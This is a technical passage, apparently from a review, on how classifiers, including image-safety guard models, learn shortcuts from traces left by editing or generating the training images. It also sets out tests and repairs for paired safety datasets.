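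### Synthetic images that balance a dataset

In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) examined what happens when developers use synthetic images to correct a bias. If most photographs of landbirds show them on land and most photographs of waterbirds show them on water, a classifier can score well using only the background. A common remedy is to generate images of the rare pairings of bird and background until all four pairings are equally common.

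The table applies this remedy to an invented set of 1,000 photographs in which 95% of the birds are on their usual background.

| Background and source | Landbirds | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Land, real | 475 | 25 |
| Water, real | 25 | 475 |
| Land, synthetic | 0 | 450 |
| Water, synthetic | 450 | 0 |

Each background now has 475 birds of each kind, so it no longer predicts the bird. Whether an image is real or synthetic doesn't predict the bird either, because there are 450 synthetic images of each kind. But the two together do. A classifier could label birds on water as landbirds if the image is synthetic and as waterbirds if it is real, and do the opposite on land. It would label 1,850 of the 1,900 images correctly, or 97.4%. On new photographs, which are all real, it would get every landbird on water wrong.

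Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding synthetic images can never fully remove such a leak. Let Y be the class, B the background and G the source, real or synthetic. Suppose that in the real photographs, background b is more common than b′ for class y and less common than b′ for class y′:

P(b | y) > P(b′ | y) and P(b′ | y′) > P(b | y′).

Then every dataset made by adding synthetic images to these photographs has

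P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y).

Knowing both an image's background and its source always reveals something about its class, because adding generated images doesn't change how many real photographs each group contains. If background and source together revealed nothing, the ratio of real photographs on land to real photographs on water would have to be the same for both kinds of bird. In the example, it is 475 to 25 for landbirds and 25 to 475 for waterbirds.

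The theorem is only about how the images are distributed. It doesn't show that a classifier can recognise synthetic images, or that a classifier that can will use this to predict the label.

### When the theorem applies to edited pairs

For edited pairs, G records whether an image is edited, and B can be any feature of the scene, such as dim light. The theorem requires unedited images of both classes, so it doesn't cover a dataset edited only from unsafe to safe, which has no unedited safe images. In that dataset, whether an image is edited fully determines its label, regardless of the light, because every edited image is safe and every unedited image is unsafe.

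The theorem does apply to pairs edited in both directions if the source photographs are biased. Suppose that 450 of 500 unsafe photographs are dim, compared with 50 of 500 safe ones, and that an editor makes a copy of each photograph with the label reversed and the light unchanged. Half of the dim images and half of the edited images are then safe, so neither dimness nor the edit trace predicts the label alone. But 450 of the 500 dim edited images are safe, compared with only 50 of the 500 dim originals. A classifier that combines the light with the edit trace can be right about 90% of the images without detecting weapons.

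This leak arises because the edits leave the light unchanged, so better preservation would not remove it. A linear probe whose features encode light and editing separately could reach an accuracy of at most 70% by exploiting the leak, because the full rule depends on the combination of the two. A neural network could learn the full rule. The theorem also applies when developers add edited images to an ordinary safety dataset that has this kind of bias.

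The theorem no longer applies if every image is edited, because no unedited photographs remain to carry the original bias. The label could still leak if one type of edit were more common among the safe images. The theorem also doesn't apply if the unedited photographs have no such bias, or if developers discard photographs until the bias is gone.

### Training on real and synthetic images separately

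To test how much the leak matters, Qraitem and colleagues trained classifiers on three datasets. In CelebA-HQ, the task was to recognise smiling, and gender was the biased feature. In UTK-Face, the task was to recognise gender, and age was the biased feature. SpuCo Animals contains big and small dogs, landbirds and waterbirds, and its bias is in the backgrounds. The team removed images from the rare groups to vary the strength of the bias from 90% to 99.9%, or from 95% for SpuCo Animals. They generated the synthetic images with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

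They compared two ways of mixing synthetic images with real ones. One fills up the rare groups, as in the bird example, and the other adds a synthetic set with equal numbers in every group. Their own method also uses a balanced synthetic set, but the classifier trains on it first and then on the real photographs alone. Each stage uses images from only one source, so the source can't help the classifier predict the label. All three methods used the same number of synthetic images.

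The table gives results on SpuCo Animals, averaged over bias levels. The worst group is the combination of animal and background on which a classifier was least accurate.

| Training data | Worst group, real images (%) | Average of groups, real images (%) | Worst group, synthetic images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6 | 68.1 | – |
| Synthetic only | 51.2 | 77.0 | – |
| Mixed, rare groups filled up | 59.5 | 75.6 | 68.7 |
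| Mixed, balanced set added | 48.9 | 76.8 | 80.7 |
| Real first, then synthetic | 59.6 | 82.8 | – |
| Synthetic first, then real | 72.6 | 83.4 | 89.2 |

Mixing was much better than using real photographs alone, so the synthetic images helped despite the leak, but training on them first helped more. Across all three datasets and all levels of bias, accuracy on the worst group averaged 70.3% with the two-stage method and 52.6% when the team mixed in a balanced set. The two-stage method also did better with a vision transformer, a different type of network, which reached 82.8% on CelebA-HQ with separate stages, compared with 64.9% and 60.1% for the two kinds of mixing.

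Training last on the kind of image used in the test evidently matters, as well as keeping the sources apart. When the team reversed the two stages, worst-group accuracy on SpuCo Animals was 59.6%, about the same as when they filled up the rare groups.

There is also some evidence that classifiers trained on mixed data used the source of an image. When developers fill up the rare groups with synthetic images, nearly all the synthetic landbirds are on water, so a classifier that learned this pattern should make more errors on synthetic landbirds on land. Its accuracy on the worst group of synthetic images was lower (68.7%) than with a balanced set (80.7%), although having few examples of that group could have the same effect. In a few example images, maps of the influential pixels also showed classifiers responding to generator errors, such as a dog's paw with three toes. This evidence is indirect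 because Qraitem and colleagues did not change the source of a test image while keeping its content, for instance by passing a photograph through an autoencoder.

### When every photograph belongs to the new classes

Research on models that learn new classes in stages provides a more extreme case. Developers may no longer be allowed to keep photographs of the old classes, so they generate replacements. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026), presented at ICML 2026, describes how this can fail. The team split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten stages of ten classes. At each stage, they trained a classifier on photographs of the new classes and Qwen-Image generations of the old ones, then tested it on photographs of every class it had learned.

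Its average accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 70.5% for training on photographs of all the classes at once. The classifier assigned most photographs of old classes to the newest classes. But when the team told it which group of ten classes to choose from, it remained accurate. It had therefore learned from the generated images how to tell the old classes apart, but it treated being a photograph as a sign of a new class.

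The team models an image's features as

z = z_sem(y) + z_dom(d) + ε,

where z_sem depends on the class y, z_dom on the source d, and ε is noise. The source dominates the classifier's decision when the difference between the two sources is much larger than the variation between classes. To test this explanation, the team generated images of the new classes as well, estimated how their features differed from those of the photographs, and suppressed that difference throughout. Accuracy rose to 67.7%, and a further step that aligned the two sources brought it to 69.7%. This recovery is good evidence that the source caused most of the failure, because poor or uninformative generated images would have remained poor after the correction.

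Having photographs of only the new classes was enough to mislead the baseline classifier, even though it appears to have trained on generated images of both old and new classes. Using two generators instead of one raised the uncorrected accuracy only from 33.0% to 39.2%, so mixing editors may do little to prevent a shortcut in safety pairs.

These images are an imperfect comparison for safety pairs. They were generated from written descriptions and replaced whole photographs, so they probably differed from real ones more than an edited image differs from its source. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026), which covers training vision-language models with contrasting images, reports an average CLIP similarity to the original of 94.7 for local edits and 72.9 for wholly generated images. The team argues that generated images invite shortcuts because their overall style is easier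 to recognise than a small difference in content. But the two images in a safety pair also differ much less in content than, say, a dog and a lorry. In the model above, the effect depends on the size of the trace relative to the difference in content, and that ratio could be high even for a faint trace.

### Artificial defects and real ones

Factories rarely have many pictures of faulty products, so researchers often make artificial ones. In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) blended textures into photographs of undamaged reusable containers. They then fitted a linear classifier to a frozen network's features, with the untouched photographs labelled good and the altered ones labelled defective. Safety pairs edited in one direction have the same structure, because every edited image gets the same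 label, and this classifier works like a linear probe. However, the alterations came from simple image processing rather than a generative editor.

On photographs of real defects, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.70. With a tenth of the real defects available for training, it reached 0.88. To see why the artificial ones worked poorly, Wahyudi and colleagues compared two directions in the features. One, d_real, is the average of the real defects minus the average of the good images. The other, d_syn, is the average change from each good photograph to its altered version. The angle θ between them is given by

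cos θ = (d_syn · d_real) / (‖d_syn‖ ‖d_real‖).

An angle of 0° means that artificial and real defects change the features in the same direction, and 90° means that the changes are unrelated. The team repeated the comparison on MVTec AD, a standard defect-detection dataset of textures and objects.

| Images | Angle between artificial and real defects | AUROC, artificial defects only | AUROC, with 10% of real defects |
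|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | 73° | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| MVTec AD objects | 65° | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| MVTec AD textures | 42° | 0.995 | 0.994 |

At 73°, a real defect moves the features only 29% as far along the artificial direction as along its own (cos 73° = 0.29). At 42°, it moves them 74% as far. The results on textures show that a classifier can work very well on real defects even when all its defective training images were artificial, but a good result on one collection does not guarantee a good result on another.

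The poor result on containers doesn't prove that the classifier used a trace of the processing. If it had learned only that trace, its AUROC on untouched photographs would have been about 0.5. Artificial damage may also look different from real damage. Safety pairs raise the same question, because a newspaper in an attacker's hand may be a poor example of what ordinary safe images contain.

Adding a few real examples to artificial training data can make a large difference. *ISP-AD* (2025), which presents a dataset of industrial defects, added nine real defects covering larger areas to its artificial training defects. For one of the imaging methods, the Matthews correlation coefficient (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing) rose by 0.21, to 0.91. The artificial defects had lacked one type of real fault, which the team had been unable to imitate.

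Generated images can also be too easy to classify. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) tested classifiers on generated images, including pictures of welds, and on matched real ones. Every classifier recognised a larger share of the generated images. The team concludes that generators tend to produce simplified, typical examples of each class instead of borderline cases. Testing a classifier on such images would overestimate its accuracy on real ones.

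### Medical images with synthetic examples in both classes

When all the training images are synthetic, a classifier can't infer the label from whether an image is real or synthetic. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (Carrión and Norouzi, 2026) trained a classifier only on synthetic images to separate malignant from benign skin conditions. Its accuracy on real photographs was 86.4%, compared with 82.4% for a classifier trained only on real photographs. Further training on real photographs raised its accuracy to 90.9%. Training on synthetic images first and real ones second also worked best for Qraitem and colleagues.

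Carrión and Norouzi trained on synthetic images based on one collection and tested on another. Using synthetic images instead of real photographs raised accuracy from 60.5% to 74.4%, but lowered it from 79.6% to 74.3% when they swapped the two collections. One of the two test sets had only 55 images.

*Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) reports a similar result for blood clots in the lungs. On one dataset, classifiers trained only on synthetic scans did about as well as classifiers trained on real ones. Training on both was no better than training on real scans alone.

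A partial leak doesn't always do harm. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) added generated images for rare classes to a set of patients' faces, which made "synthetic" a sign of a rare class. Accuracy on real photographs still improved, and in one configuration the average over the classes rose from 64.0% to 69.4%. The rare classes had few real images, so the extra information apparently outweighed any shortcut.

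Researchers who see no benefit from synthetic images often suspect that the classifier learned a shortcut. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) warns that a classifier can learn signals specific to the source instead of features of the tumour, especially when the share of synthetic images is high. The clearest sign of harm came from a random forest, a simple classifier that was trained on features from a frozen network. Unlike a network trained from start to finish, it could not adapt those features to the medical images, and a linear probe has the same limitation. However, the team inferred the shortcut from the drop in performance and did not test for it separately.

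### What a probe learned from photographs with a missing part

*MissingBench-Verified* gives the most detailed example of the problem for linear probes. Each of its 452 edited images, made from 175 photographs, lacks one part that the object needs to work, such as a kettle's spout. Nano Banana 2 removed the part in 64% of cases, and a manual eraser tool was used in the other 36%. Annotators saw more flaws in the edited images than in the originals.

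Nine recent vision-language models recognised that the part was missing in 40% to 70% of the edited images, while the annotators did so 98% of the time. The team wanted to know whether models fail to detect the missing part or detect it but leave it out of their answers. They trained a linear probe at each layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model small enough to run locally, to separate edited images from originals. They kept all images based on the same photograph together in either the training set or the test set, so the probe couldn't benefit from having seen the scene before. They also resized each edited image to match its original.

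From the second layer onwards, the probe reached AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.94. The model's answers, given without reasoning, separated the images with an AUROC of 0.82. When the model reasoned first, it reported the missing part in only 29% of the edited images. This could mean that the model encodes the missing part but loses that information before it answers. But the probe had learned to separate edited images from originals, so it may have been detecting traces of the edit, as the team acknowledges.

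Two results make this more likely. The probe already scored 0.87 after the first layer, when the model had had little chance to relate the image to the part named in the question. The team also trained probes on small areas of the image. A probe on an area far from the missing part scored 0.734, and one on the part's original location scored 0.727. If the missing part were the main cue, the second probe should have done better. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the model mixes information between areas of the image before the probe reads them.

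Comparing the two editing tools would help to separate the explanations. Nano Banana 2 redraws the whole picture, so a probe that reads this trace should do better on its edits than on those from the eraser. The team reports no such comparison, although the released data record which tool produced each image. The published figures still allow a rough calculation. The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the two tools, weighted by their shares of the edits. Even if the probe recognised every Nano Banana edit perfectly, an overall score of 0.94 would require

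(0.94 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.83

on the eraser's edits. At its best layers, the probe must therefore have responded to something in those edits too, which could be the missing part or a trace of the eraser.

The team then tried to improve the model's answers by steering, or adding a fixed vector to its internal state as it processes an image. The vector was the average difference between the model's internal states for edited and original images at layer 27, and the team tested it on 179 new pairs. With the largest vector, the model reported the part missing in 65.2% of edited images, up from 27.9%. It also wrongly reported the part missing in 21.8% of originals, up from 2.8%. The average of its accuracy on edited images and its accuracy on originals rose from 62.6% to 71.7%.

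This doesn't show that the vector represents a missing part. The model originally answered "not visible" far too rarely, so any vector that made that answer more common could have raised the average. The published tests don't include a random vector for comparison.

Adding the probe's direction at layer 18 made "not visible" more common when the model answered without reasoning, from 37.4% to 54.7% for edited images and from 5.6% to 13.4% for originals. Adding it at layer 27 left the answers given after reasoning almost unchanged, although the probe separated edited images from originals well at that layer. A probe can therefore find information that the model barely uses for its answer. But in a guard model built from a linear probe, the probe makes the safety decision, so any edit trace it picks up can affect that decision.

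### Editing the test images to expose a shortcut

Researchers can measure whether a classifier uses a feature by changing only that feature in the test images. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) developed this test for features such as pacemakers in chest X-rays. Many patients with heart disease have a pacemaker, so a classifier can learn to detect the device instead of the disease.

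Weng and colleagues test whether classifiers rely on a suspected feature by training them on three versions of a dataset, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive images contain it. They then use a diffusion model to add or remove the feature in test images and measure how much each classifier's confidence changes. If the change is larger for classifiers trained on more biased data, they were using the feature. The editing also leaves traces in the test images, but the classifier trained on the balanced 50% version provides a baseline, because the feature did not help it predict the label during training.

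Edited images can also reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut, provided that the editing itself doesn't predict the label. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes classifiers trained to detect fluid around the lungs in data where the view (the direction of the X-ray) was related to the diagnosis. After the team added edited copies that showed a different view but kept the diagnosis, the classifiers relied less on the view and were no worse at detecting the fluid. The team tested them on images from a different generator, because the classifiers might otherwise only have become used to the first generator's output. The experiments also included a control that altered images without a generative model.

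In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) edit an image until a classifier changes its answer. A person or a more reliable model then checks whether the relevant feature really changed. Suppose a classifier for blond hair changes its answer when an edit turns a blond woman into a blond man. The hair is still blond, so the edited image keeps the original label and goes into the training data. Because an edited image can have the same label as its source, whether an image was edited becomes a less reliable cue to its label. Bender and colleagues report better results than competing methods on five datasets.

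*PRISM* (2025) edited chest X-rays to remove medical devices such as tubes. The original classifier still detected the devices after they were removed, probably because devices and fluid around the lungs often occurred together in the data. After training with edited images, the classifier correctly predicted no device. The paper concludes that the classifier had learned what the devices look like, but one that had learned to recognise edited X-rays and predict no device in them would also have been correct on these images.

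### Evidence from safety classifiers

There is little direct evidence on whether safety classifiers learn edit traces instead of safety-relevant content. In Lee's thesis, a linear classifier trained on redrawn safe images often labelled ordinary safe images unsafe. This is the closest result to that failure, but the errors could have other explanations. Helbling and colleagues found that edited images improved their probes on unedited photographs, but they kept ordinary safe photographs in the training data, which makes edit traces less predictive of the label.

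Piao and colleagues trained a full guard model on edited images, but their detailed results give only limited support for a benefit. Apart from a large gain under the policy that allows everything, the model scored only 0.7 to 2.8 points higher than the version trained on the original data. Under the strictest policy, it scored 66.2, while the same model without any safety training scored 70.3. The edits are unlikely to be the main reason for this gap, because the version trained on the original data scored even lower, at 64.7. Still, a guard model that treated edited images as safe would do badly under this policy, which counts some of them as unsafe.

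Piao and colleagues tested the version trained on the original data on two ordinary safety benchmarks. It scored 62.4 on UnsafeBench and 71.8 on LlavaGuard's own benchmark. The main results include no such scores for the version trained on edited images, so they don't show whether its improvement carries over to unedited photographs.

No published experiment seems to have trained a safety classifier on edited pairs and then tested it on both unedited safe photographs and edited unsafe ones. A classifier that treats edit traces as a sign of safety would misclassify both kinds of image.

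## Tests and repairs for a paired dataset

Until someone runs that experiment on safety classifiers, people who build or use edited pairs have to check their own data for leaks. There are several easy tests and several repairs, but each deals with only some of the leaks. A useful first step is to count how many of the safe images and how many of the unsafe images have been through the editor.

### Counting edits under each label

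Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and a share p of them are edited in the reverse direction, from a safe photograph to an unsafe image. The table shows the number of images of each kind, with values for p = 0.2.

| | Edited | Unedited |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1,000(1 − p) = 800 | 1,000p = 200 |
| Unsafe | 1,000p = 200 | 1,000(1 − p) = 800 |

If a share p of the edits make a safe image unsafe and the rest make an unsafe image safe, a classifier that uses only the edit trace can label edited images safe and unedited ones unsafe and be right for a share 1 − p of the images. With the opposite labels, it is right for a share p. Its best accuracy is therefore the larger of p and 1 − p, which is 100% if all edits run in one direction, 80% if a fifth of them run in reverse, and 50% if the two directions are equally common.

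An equal split can still leak the label if adding an object leaves a different trace from removing one. Suppose a classifier recognises every edited image and can tell additions from removals with accuracy q. An addition means that the image is unsafe and a removal means that it is safe, so the classifier labels a share q of the edited images correctly. It has to guess on the unedited half. Its accuracy is

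½ × q + ½ × ½ = 0.25 + q/2,

which is 65% for q = 0.8 and 75% for q = 1. If it sees both images of a pair, it can also give the unedited image the opposite label, and it then gets a share q of the pairs entirely right.

Editing models seem to handle removals differently from other edits. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) used a Google model to make 16 types of small edit for a test of vision-language models. They discarded 22.4% of all attempted edits, but 41% of attempted removals. Replacing a knife with a newspaper in half of the pairs and a newspaper with a knife in the other half should leave more similar traces, because the model draws a new object each time.

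The edit directions also have to balance within each category. Suppose 500 pairs about violence were all edited from unsafe to safe, and 500 pairs about smoking were all edited from safe to unsafe. Overall p is 0.5, but a classifier that recognises the topic and the edit trace can label every image correctly.

### Hiding the edited region

Researchers can test whether anything outside the edit predicts the label by blanking out the edited region and training a classifier on the rest of the picture. The two images of a pair should be the same there, so the classifier should do no better than guessing.

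The idea has a precedent in natural language inference, where a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tested classifiers that were given only the hypothesis. On six of ten datasets, they did significantly better than always giving the most common answer, apparently because word choice and grammar revealed some labels.

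Researchers still use this baseline. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a language model turns the hypothesis h into features z = g(h), and a final layer turns these into a probability for each label:

p̂ = softmax(Uz + c).

Training adjusts the weights U and c in the usual way. For image pairs, h is the part of the picture outside the edit. The 2018 paper recommends comparing every new model with a version that is given only the hypothesis. Safety benchmark makers could likewise publish a background-only score alongside the guard models' scores.

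Nebioglu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on existing detectors of AI-generated images. On photographs and ordinary inpainted images, the detector Corvi2023 was right 94.9% of the time when given only the background, 94.2% when given the whole picture, and 74.7% when given only the inpainted region.

Their results also show that the test itself can easily go wrong. After the team restored the original background, both versions had the same background pixels, so every detector should have scored exactly 50%, but the published scores range from 43.3% to 61.5%. Something else must have differed between the images, perhaps the way the team blanked out the region. It is safest to cover the same area in both images of a pair, with a margin wide enough to hide any blocks where JPEG compression mixed edited and unedited pixels.

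A good score doesn't always mean that the editor left a trace. Removing a knife should also remove its shadow, and if that shadow falls outside the covered area, its absence predicts the label.

### How to read a score of 53%

Suppose a background-only classifier is right about 53% of 1,000 held-out images. The usual 95% confidence interval is

0.53 ± 1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 / 1,000) = 0.53 ± 0.031,

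or 49.9% to 56.1%. The result is compatible with no leak at all, but also with one that allows 56% accuracy. Narrowing the interval to one point on either side would take about 9,600 images, more than three times as many as Helbling and colleagues' whole dataset.

The formula assumes that the images are independent, but the two images in a pair are not. If the 1,000 images form 500 pairs, the classifier will often give both images in a pair the same label because their backgrounds look almost identical, and so it will get exactly one right. Only pairs in which it gets both right or both wrong provide evidence about a leak.

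In a test on 500 pairs, an accuracy of 53% means that there are 30 more pairs with both images classified correctly than with both wrong. If the counts are 65 and 35, this is good evidence of a leak, because chance alone would produce such an uneven split only about 0.4% of the time. If they are 265 and 235, the difference could easily be chance. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a report on this test should give both counts.

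Using several edits of the same photograph has the opposite effect and makes the simple interval too narrow. Delisle and Perona made about 22 edits of each scene. When they allowed for this by resampling whole scenes, the confidence intervals for the models they tested became 27% to 71% wider. A 71% increase would widen the margin in the example from 3.1 to 5.3 points. As in *MissingBench-Verified*, all versions of a photograph should also stay together in either the training or the test set.

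A score near 50% doesn't rule out a leak inside the edited region, because the classifier may have been too weak to find one. The linear probes of Zhou and colleagues, for example, missed most autoencoder round trips. One control is to put the images with one label through a round trip, train the same kind of classifier on the result, and check that it finds this known trace.

### Testing size, format and colour

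A much quicker test gives a simple classifier only the file size, dimensions, compression settings, and the average and spread of each colour. It runs in minutes and finds the kind of leak that Barrios and Barrios discovered in MSSBench.

The test should cover both the stored files and the resized images that the guard model receives. It should also compare the two images within each pair, because a small shift in brightness is easiest to find that way. If brightness is unrelated to the label, the safe image should be brighter in about half of the pairs. For 1,000 pairs, the number with a brighter safe image should be between about 469 and 531 in 95% of datasets.

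Passing this test is weak evidence that the pixels are free of traces. The Nano Banana edits that Nguyen and colleagues prepared nearly passed it, yet forensic detectors recognised them almost perfectly.

### Measuring the effect of a sham edit

The tests so far show whether a leak exists, but a guard model may not use it. To check whether it does, researchers can use the editor to make a change that leaves an unsafe image unsafe, and compare the guard model's scores before and after. For example, they can change the colour of a cup on the counter and leave the man, the knife and the label as they were.

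Let s be the guard model's danger score, x the unsafe photograph, h the sham edit and e the safe edit. The drop in the score from x to e then has two parts:

s(x) − s(e) = [s(x) − s(h)] + [s(h) − s(e)].

The first bracket is the effect of the processing, and the second is the effect of removing the knife from an already processed image. If the average scores are 0.90 for the photographs, 0.75 for the sham edits and 0.20 for the safe edits, processing accounts for 0.15 of the total drop of 0.70. Without the sham edit, the whole drop would look like a response to the knife.

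Counting only changed verdicts can hide an effect. A score that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 still gives the verdict "unsafe", but the same influence could change the verdict on a less obvious image. Comparing the scores themselves is better, preferably before the model converts them to probabilities, because that conversion compresses differences near 0 and 1.

A stable score shows only that the trace left by this kind of sham edit doesn't affect this guard model. A plain round trip through the encoder and decoder reproduces the decoder's trace but not the transformer's, and changing the colour of a cup may alter less of the picture than replacing a knife. A classifier trained later on the same pairs could still learn to use a trace that doesn't affect the tested model.

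### Unedited photographs and unfamiliar editors

A classifier trained on pairs also needs a test on ordinary photographs, both safe and unsafe, that have never been edited. A classifier that had only learned to recognise edits would call them all unsafe. This test is the closest to real use, because most uploads aren't edits of this kind.

A classifier that scores well on ordinary photographs may still misjudge edited ones, because it may have learned to treat edit traces as a sign of safety as well as to recognise weapons. Testing for this requires edited images that are still unsafe, which sham edits can provide. The results should then give the accuracy for each cell of the table above. For example, a classifier could be right about 98% of edited safe images, 97% of unedited unsafe ones, 60% of unedited safe ones and 55% of edited unsafe ones. It would appear 97.5% accurate on held-out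 pairs edited from unsafe to safe, but its average accuracy over the four kinds of image would be 77.5%.

An "unedited" photograph may also have been altered by AI. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* reports that some smartphone photographs contained traces like those of synthetic images, probably because phones now enhance pictures with AI. A safety classifier that learned to associate these traces with safety might treat pictures from different phones differently.

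Another test is to train the classifier on pairs from some editors and test it on pairs from an editor it has never seen. A large drop in accuracy suggests that it learned the traces of particular editors. Forensic classifiers show such drops. Nebioglu and colleagues trained some on a mixture of ordinary and restored inpainting, and these recognised restored edits with at most 69.4% accuracy for inpainting models seen in training and 58.6% for unseen ones. A safety classifier's accuracy could also drop for reasons unrelated to traces, for example because the new editor often fails to remove the weapon.

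If accuracy does not drop on a held-out editor, that is weak evidence that the classifier ignores edit traces, because different editors can leave similar ones. The detector B-Free, described in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, was trained on generated images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 alone, yet it reached 98.9% accuracy on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 92.3% on images from FLUX. The held-out editor should therefore come from a different company and use a different autoencoder and watermark.

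### Making the files uniform

The simplest repair is to give every image the same dimensions, file format and compression setting. This prevents a classifier from using file properties and removes some of the differences in sharpness.

The repair has to treat both images of a pair alike. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* describes two datasets in which real and fake images were treated differently. In 2013, researchers noticed that the forged and genuine images in a dataset for detecting tampering had different JPEG quality settings. In a more recent dataset, the makers had resized all the real images to one resolution but left the generated ones unchanged, so the resizing revealed which images were real.

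A sensible way to make safety pairs is to shrink the photograph to the editor's output size, edit that smaller copy, and keep the unedited copy as the source image. Both images then start from the same pixels, although they have still been compressed differently.

Stronger compression weakens the edit trace without reliably removing it. When Nebioglu and colleagues blurred inpainted images, added a spot of light or compressed them at JPEG quality 80, one commercial detector still scored at least 69% and another at least 88%. Zhou and colleagues tested AI-generated pictures that had passed through social media apps. DDA, the detector from *Dual Data Alignment*, flagged 53.2% of them, down from 89.5% for the original files. A linear probe on DINOv3 flagged 71.2%, down from 93.0%. Processing strong enough to hide the trace can also blur the small objects that many safety labels depend on.

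Removing metadata is easy and worth doing, but it leaves any watermark in the pixels. File names and the order of the images can leak the label too, so both should be random. The builder should keep the name of the editor, the instruction and the edit direction in a separate table, because later tests need them.

### Matching photographs with their own reconstructions

Researchers who build detectors for AI-generated images have tried to make real and generated images differ only in the generator's trace. Safety researchers want to remove that trace along with the other differences, but they can use some of the same methods, and the results show which differences are hardest to remove.

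B-Free compares several ways of generating images to match 51,517 photographs from COCO. A detector trained with images generated from descriptions of the photographs reached 61.9% accuracy on ten test sets. Replacing those images with copies of the photographs passed through an autoencoder raised accuracy to 80.7%. AUROC rose only from 0.935 to 0.946, so most of the accuracy gain came from a decision threshold that suited unfamiliar images better.

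For the final version, the team also regenerated whole pictures with the same content by running the diffusion process of an inpainting model with an empty mask. It then replaced objects in some images, restored the original background in some of these, and added ordinary distortions such as noise and scaling. With all these steps, accuracy reached 96.4%.

*Dual Data Alignment*, which gave DDA its name, also corrects the difference in fine detail that a round trip leaves. The method replaces the highest frequencies of the reconstruction with those of the photograph. It then blends the two images,

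x_mix = r × x_real + (1 − r) × x_syn,

with a random share r of the real one. Compared with training on plain round trips, this raised accuracy from 86.2% to 95.5% on GenImage and from 85.2% to 94.6% on Synthbuster, another collection of real and generated images.

Neither method removed every bias. *Dual Data Alignment* criticises B-Free for not matching file formats, since a detector could still use JPEG compression as a shortcut. DDA did less well on heavily processed images, scoring 74.3% on one collection from the internet. Both detectors also relied on the re-decoded background. When Nebioglu and colleagues restored the original background of inpainted images, DDA's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 58.4% and B-Free's from 97.4% to 81.1%. B-Free may have lost less because its training images included edits with restored backgrounds.

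Checks of a repair should always include a classifier trained on the repaired pairs themselves, because an existing detector can miss a trace that such a classifier would learn. In one test, SAFE, a detector that relies on frequencies, flagged 93% of plain round trips but only 0.5% of round trips with matched high frequencies. Anyone checking the images with SAFE would have concluded that the trace was gone. However, a detector trained on these frequency-matched images flagged 94.3% of them and only 3.2% of real photographs.

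### Restoring the original background

Pasting the source's pixels back around the edit removes the trace from the background completely. If x is the source image, e the edited one and M a mask that is 1 inside the edited region and 0 elsewhere, the repaired image is

x′ = M × e + (1 − M) × x.

Some tools, including Photoshop's Generative Fill, can restore the original pixels automatically. Adding artificial grain is no substitute. Nebioglu and colleagues removed the noise from inpainted images and added new noise with the statistics of a camera sensor, but the detector Corvi2023 was still right 83.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% after they restored the original pixels. The new noise had the right strength but lacked the particular camera's noise pattern and the traces of the photograph's earlier compression.

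Restoring the background leaves the edited region unchanged and creates a border around it. In *Order within Chaos*, Wang and colleagues measure how much each pixel differs from its neighbours, and argue that this difference is unusually large along the edge of a generated region, where two kinds of texture meet. They discuss images joined inside the compressed code, but pasted pixels should produce a similar jump. To check for a seam, a builder can compare the average difference along the border in the edited image with the average along the same line in the source.

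A gradually blended border is harder to see. Nebioglu and colleagues found that existing detectors did equally badly on images with sharp and with blended borders, so these detectors did not depend on a sharp seam. But they didn't train a classifier on blended images. If only the safe images have a blended border, a classifier could learn to recognise the blending too.

Pasting fails when the editor has changed the framing. In Tang and colleagues' example, Nano Banana Pro cropped 32 of 1,536 rows of pixels. If the editor cropped the top and bottom equally and the builder stretches the result back to full height, objects near those edges are about 16 pixels out of place. A hand pasted there would no longer meet its wrist. Software can estimate and reverse the shift, but the resampling softens the edited region. If the editor has warped the scene unevenly, no single correction will fit, and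 the pair is better discarded. Giving the editor an image whose shape it can reproduce exactly avoids some of these cases.

### Putting both images through the editor

Sham edits can repair a dataset as well as test it. If the builder replaces each unsafe photograph with a sham edit of it, all 2,000 images in the toy dataset are edited, so the presence of an edit no longer predicts the label.

A sham edit works only to the extent that it leaves the same trace as the real one. A round trip is the easiest to make, but B-Free found that adding the diffusion process left lower-frequency traces that a round trip alone did not. An instruction to change something unimportant comes closer to matching the real edit. Replacing the knife with a different knife comes closest, because the editor then draws a new object in the same place, as it does when it draws the newspaper.

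Sham edits also solve part of the problem with seams. The builder can cut the same region out of the sham edit and the real edit and paste each into the original photograph. Both images then have the same background, a border in the same place and a region drawn by the same decoder. They differ only in whether the region shows a knife or a newspaper, and possibly in how convincingly the editor drew it. No published safety dataset seems to have used this combination.

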